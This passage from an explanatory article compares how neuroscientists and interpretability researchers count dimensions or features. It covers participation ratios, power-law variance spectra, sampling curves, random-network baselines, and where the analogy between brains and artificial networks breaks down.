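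The texts also affect what a latent or neuron seems to mean. Researchers usually interpret a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a BERT neuron's most activating sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious pattern, but its most activating sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. Each dataset covers only part of the activation space, so the sentences in it that most activate a neuron may share something that the neuron doesn't represent in general.

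The choice of inputs can change a count in either direction. Two latents that seem identical on news articles may respond differently to legal documents, so merging them would make the count too low. Counting a latent once would also be too low if it seems to represent a single concept in one corpus but responds to several unrelated ones in another. But if two latents split one feature by context, a narrow corpus might contain only one of the contexts, and the count would be correct only because the other context was missing.

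### Reading a sampling curve

Any count of dimensions or features therefore depends on both the network and the distribution of inputs. Plotting the count against the number of inputs shows the effect of sample size, which a single number cannot show.

The participation ratio's curve can be extrapolated modestly beyond the inputs sampled. Using only P inputs raises 1/PR by about 1/P, so a plot of 1/PR against 1/P should be nearly a straight line, and extending it to 1/P = 0 estimates the participation ratio for unlimited inputs. For example, participation ratios of 50 from 100 inputs and 91 from 1,000 point to a limit of about 100. This works because the participation ratio depends mostly on directions with a large variance, which even a small sample measures fairly well. Rare features make up most of the feature count, so its curve can't be extrapolated in the same way.

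If the curve for features is still rising, the sample is too small to give a total. If the curve levels off, the sample may contain nearly all the features these inputs can activate, the dictionary may have run out of latents, or the remaining features may be too rare to affect the curve. Training wider dictionaries on the larger samples would test whether the number of latents is the limit. Adding a new kind of text would test whether the plateau is specific to the inputs sampled. For example, if a curve based on English prose has levelled off and rises again when computer code is added, the plateau applied to English prose and not to the network as a whole.

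Sampling curves are also useful for comparing two layers or two networks if the inputs and the method are the same. The comparison should use the whole curves, because a single sample size can put the two in the wrong order, as the one-second windows did for the natural film and the gratings.

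## What has neuroscience learned from its own dispute over dimensionality?

Neuroscientists make such comparisons with far less data, and can usually record only a small fraction of the neurons involved. For two decades they have disagreed about whether the activity of large groups of neurons is low- or high-dimensional. Some of the disagreement came from using different measures or tasks, but some is about what the data show.

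### From a few components to thousands

In the early 2000s, researchers who recorded dozens to hundreds of neurons at once began to find that a few components explained most of the activity. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?*, gives examples from the locust olfactory system and the primate premotor and prefrontal cortex. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues analysed a reaching task in which the activity of 109 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex had a participation ratio of only 7.1.

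*Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers predicted monkeys' choices from activity in higher visual cortex. Predictions from the first principal component alone were almost as accurate as predictions from the whole dataset. Exceptions to this low dimensionality include the prefrontal neurons with mixed selectivity, whose dimensionality came close to its maximum of 24 in a memory task.

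Larger recordings in mice gave a different result. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, analysed the responses of about 10,000 neurons to natural images and found that the variance of the j-th principal component fell roughly as 1/j. The pattern persisted when they removed the power law from the images' own spectrum, so the statistics of the images alone do not explain it. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) found a similar slope in macaques, but from only 166 neurons, and called for larger recordings to confirm it.

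A spectrum that falls as 1/j has no natural cutoff, because components 11 to 100 together hold about as much variance as components 101 to 1,000. If 10,000 components followed this rule exactly, the first ten would hold 30% of the variance, about 1,400 would be needed to reach 80%, and the participation ratio would be 58. Someone could call the same activity low- or high-dimensional by choosing which of these numbers to report.

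The largest recording so far covers about a million neurons across the mouse cortex. Manley, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons reveal unbounded scaling*, found that the number of dimensions kept growing as they included more neurons. Sixteen dimensions related to the animals' behaviour held half of the variance, and thousands of others shared the rest. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90% of the dimensions were unrelated to the mice's spontaneous movements or to sensory input. The researchers don't know what these dimensions do. Despite the word "unbounded" in the paper's title, nobody can yet check whether the growth continues beyond a million neurons.

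### Counting dimensions or weighting them

Other large recordings seem to contradict this growth. Dahmen and colleagues recorded 125 to 520 neurons per session in mouse visual cortex and calculated that in a larger population the participation ratio would level off by a few thousand neurons. They checked the method on 275 neurons from a separate recording of more than 10,000, and the predictions agreed well with the values measured in the larger samples. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* (2025) also reports a bounded dimensionality, and attributes the contrast with Manley and colleagues' results to differences in method.

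One such difference is whether the measure weights dimensions by their variance. Manley and colleagues counted every dimension with a signal they could distinguish from noise, however small its variance. Suppose that sixteen dimensions share half of the variance equally, and 1,000 others share the other half equally. The participation ratio is then 63. If the number of weaker dimensions rises to 10,000, the plain count grows almost tenfold, but the participation ratio rises only to 63.9 and can never exceed 64. So the participation ratio can level off while the plain count keeps growing, even in the same recording. Dahmen and colleagues note that their conclusion need not hold for unweighted counts. They also describe their values as low only relative to the number of neurons, since the participation ratio was still at least in the hundreds.

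Choosing a measure doesn't settle every disagreement. Pospisil and Pillow, in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, reanalysed mouse visual cortex responses with new statistical tools for noisy data. They found a broken power law, in which variance falls off faster across the later components than across the earlier ones, and concluded that the activity has substantially fewer dimensions than Stringer and colleagues had argued.

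A change in the tail of the variance spectrum can greatly change estimates of dimensionality. Suppose there are 10,000 components and the variance of the jth falls as 1/j. Reaching 80% of the variance then takes 1,400 components, and the participation ratio is 58. If the variance instead falls as 1/j² after the hundredth component, those figures drop to 78 and 23. The first hundred components have the same variances in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the later components, which are the hardest to measure.

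### Circuits, tasks or definitions?

One explanation for low dimensionality is that the brain's wiring permits only some patterns of activity. The most direct evidence comes from brain–computer interfaces, where researchers choose which patterns of activity move a cursor. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds* describes an experiment in which Sadtler and colleagues showed that monkeys can't freely produce patterns outside the usual set. The researchers could require any pattern, so the limit can't have come from the design of an ordinary reaching task. In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) also found that the main patterns of activity in monkeys' motor cortex were largely the same across several wrist and reaching tasks.

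Dahmen and colleagues propose a mechanism for such a limit. Neurons in the cortex excite and inhibit one another through many indirect paths, which creates weak correlations throughout the population. They summarise the strength of this feedback in a number R, which is 0 without any feedback and 1 at the point where the network becomes unstable. For a large network of m neurons, they derive

PR / m = (1 − R²)².

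When R is 0.8, the participation ratio is 13% of the number of neurons, and at 0.9 it is only 3.6%. They estimated that R was above 0.8 in 93% of the activity states they identified in visual cortex. In this range, a small change in R greatly changes the participation ratio, which may be why dimensionality often differed by half or more between two states of the same animal. These mice had no task to limit their activity, but they faced a plain grey screen, which gave their visual cortex little to respond to.

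Another explanation is that the experiments were too simple. For example, the neural task complexity of reaching in eight directions limits the participation ratio of the neural activity to about ten. Perich writes that we should probably expect low dimensionality from typical laboratory tasks, and that motor cortex appears higher-dimensional when animals make a broad range of movements. The circuit could also limit dimensionality, but we can't tell from a task that needs only seven dimensions whether the circuit could produce 70 or 700.

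The remaining possibility is that both descriptions are correct because they refer to different quantities, such as intrinsic and embedding dimensionality. Jazayeri and Ostojic link intrinsic dimensionality to what the activity encodes and embedding dimensionality to how the brain processes it. In one of their examples, activity in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex of mice had an intrinsic dimensionality of about three, with two of those dimensions corresponding to the animal's position. But the activity lay on a surface so twisted that its embedding dimensionality was much larger.

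They suggest that extra linear dimensions help other brain areas extract one variable without interference from the rest. In monkeys' motor cortex, for instance, the activity that prepares a movement lies in a subspace perpendicular to that of the activity during the movement, which may keep preparation from triggering the movement too early. But too many dimensions can make generalising to new situations harder, so the best embedding dimensionality may depend on the task.

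This is a proposal about function, and Jazayeri and Ostojic acknowledge that nobody has shown directly that brain areas communicate through perpendicular linear readouts. They also warn that most methods seem to overestimate both kinds of dimensionality in noisy data.

Perich uses the same distinction to argue that there is probably no real disagreement. Perich compares neural activity to an article printed on a sheet of paper and folded into an origami crane. The sheet is intrinsically two-dimensional, but the crane occupies three dimensions. Principal component analysis would reveal the crane's shape, but reading the article requires unfolding the paper. Similarly, neural activity that takes 900 of 1,000 principal components to describe could still have a much simpler structure. Perich warns that treating any single notion of dimensionality as a complete measure of neural computation could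 distract researchers from the processes they want to understand.

The warning is sound, but the distinction between embedding and intrinsic dimensionality doesn't resolve every dispute. Manley and colleagues counted linear dimensions, as did Dahmen and colleagues, so the distinction doesn't explain the gap between their results. Pospisil and Pillow disagree with Stringer and colleagues about the shape of the same spectrum.

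### A random network as the baseline

If low dimensionality is evidence of specially organised wiring, it should be lower than in a network without such organisation. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested this with a model whose connections are random. Neuron i receives an input current uᵢ, which changes over time as

duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ rⱼ + fᵢ.

Here rⱼ is the firing rate of neuron j, an S-shaped function of its current, and fᵢ is a constant input from outside the network. The connection strengths Jᵢⱼ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance g²/m, where m is the number of neurons. Without outside input, activity dies away if g is below 1 and fluctuates chaotically if g is above 1. Zhao and colleagues used 800 neurons and set g to 3. They represented each behavioural context, such as one kind of movement, with a different random set of constant inputs.

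They calculated the participation ratio for recordings of different lengths and compared it with data from monkeys' premotor and motor cortex during reaches in eight directions. The random network model didn't fit the data for windows shorter than the time over which activity stays correlated, which they attribute to details of individual neurons that the model leaves out. For longer windows, the model's dimensionality could be as low as that of the monkeys' neural activity.

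A low participation ratio from such a short recording is weak evidence for any kind of wiring, so this agreement doesn't show that motor cortex is wired randomly. At these recording lengths, the model's possible predictions span only about three dimensions, and they differ only marginally from the prediction for neurons that don't interact. The agreement is also tentative, because the theory is least reliable for the strong outside inputs that nearly end the network's chaotic activity.

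The result is compatible with the explanation by Dahmen and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Strong feedback can restrict activity even when the individual connections are random, so "circuit constraint" can mean either strong coupling in general or a special pattern of connections. Zhao and colleagues challenge only the inference from low dimensionality to a special pattern. Dahmen and colleagues have separate, direct evidence for non-random wiring. They tested more than 32,000 possible connections in mouse visual cortex and found that pairs of neurons connect in both directions more often than chance would predict.

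Zhao and colleagues suggest measurements that might reveal more than a single dimensionality. One is how the dimensionality changes with the strength of the outside input. In the random network, the long-run value first rises by about 50% and then falls, a pattern that should be easier to detect than an absolute number. Another compares the directions in which activity fluctuates in two contexts. If C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices, the similarity of their orientations is

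OS = tr(C₁C₂) / √(tr C₁² × tr C₂²).

The similarity equals 1 when the matrices are the same and 0 when the two clouds share no dimensions. Two randomly oriented clouds with participation ratios of 100 in a space of 1,000 neurons would have an average similarity of 0.1. In the model, two contexts with nearly identical inputs can produce similar average activity but fluctuations with substantially different orientations. Comparing dimensionalities would miss a difference in orientation, because two clouds can have the same participation ratio and no directions in common.

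### What carries over to features

Anyone counting features in an artificial network faces the same choice between a plain count, such as the number of live latents, and a weighted one, such as the effective number of features. The two counts don't necessarily conflict if one levels off as a dictionary widens and the other keeps growing. A claim about the size of a representation therefore needs to include the formula and any threshold.

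The random-network study also suggests checking, before collecting data, whether the hypotheses predict different values at the available sample size. For example, 1,000 and 10,000 features with equal variances and random directions in 100 dimensions give participation ratios of 91 and 99, but with only 100 inputs these would be about 48 and 50. A measured value of 49 would fit both hypotheses about equally well. Comparing a trained network with a null model, such as the same network with random weights, is useful only if the measure could distinguish them.

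The neuroscience results also support varying the inputs and analysing them both separately and together. Rouse and Schieber (2018), in *Condition-Dependent Neural Dimensions Progressively Shift during Reach to Grasp*, found that the dimensions distinguishing different reaches and objects changed progressively during each movement. Pooling data from the whole movement would give more dimensions than were in use at any one moment. A language model may similarly use different directions at the beginning and end of a text, or for prose and code. The orientation measure could test this by comparing the covariance matrices for the two kinds of input.

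Low-variance directions need a separate test because variance doesn't show how much a direction matters. In Rouse and Schieber's recordings, the activity related to where the monkey reached and what it grasped was a third as large as either the activity common to all movements or the noise. A cutoff based on total variance could keep the common activity and discard the activity that distinguishes one movement from another.

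Studies of human brain scans raise a similar concern. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) reports a power-law spectrum across almost four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions, and argues that the leading components miss most of the information about what people are seeing. *Low-variance dimensions of cortical activity carry behaviorally relevant information* tested whether the later components matter for perception. The researchers used brain responses to natural scenes to group images with extreme values on particular components, then asked 80 people which of two groups looked more like a reference image. Components 10 to 100 were as relevant to these judgements as the first ten, although the researchers saw no obvious meaning in the later ones.

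These judgements show that the later components are related to perception, but not that other brain areas use them. The thousands of unexplained dimensions in the mouse cortex raise the same problem, because a reliable signal could help control behaviour or could be a by-product of some other process. In an artificial network, researchers can test which components matter by removing them. Llama's predictions depended on a much smaller share of the components in attention outputs than in the residual stream, so no single variance cutoff would suit both.

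### Where the comparison fails

Much of the dispute in neuroscience comes from limits on measurement that artificial networks don't have. Urai and colleagues estimated in 2021 that it could be another two decades to a century before we can record every neuron in a mouse's brain. In an artificial layer of fixed width m, we can read all m neurons on every input, so how dimensionality grows with the number of recorded neurons is not an open question.

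An artificial network also produces the same activations each time it receives the same input, unless it includes deliberate randomness, whereas a brain's response varies from trial to trial. Pospisil and Pillow needed special methods to separate the signal from this variation. For an artificial network, the eigenvalues for a given set of inputs are exact apart from rounding.

Researchers can also easily collect more samples from a language model. A one-second reach may contain only ten independent samples of brain activity, but researchers can run a language model on hundreds of millions of words. With 100 million independent inputs, sampling error lowers a participation ratio of 1,000 by only about 0.001%, although the rarest features may still be missing from the sample.

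It is also much easier to intervene on an artificial network than on a brain. Training a monkey to use a brain–computer interface takes surgery and many sessions, and researchers can record and influence only some of its neurons. With an artificial network, they can remove any direction from its activations, rerun the same inputs and measure every change in the output.

Neuroscientists often know the variable they are looking for, such as the direction a mouse is facing, but nobody has a comparable list of variables for a language model. The unexplained dimensions of activity in the mouse cortex are a closer parallel to language models, because researchers can measure that activity without knowing what it represents.

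Exact measurement also makes one of neuroscience's criteria useless. Manley and colleagues could count the dimensions whose signal stood out from noise. In an artificial layer without noise, every direction with any variance would pass that test, so the count would usually be m.
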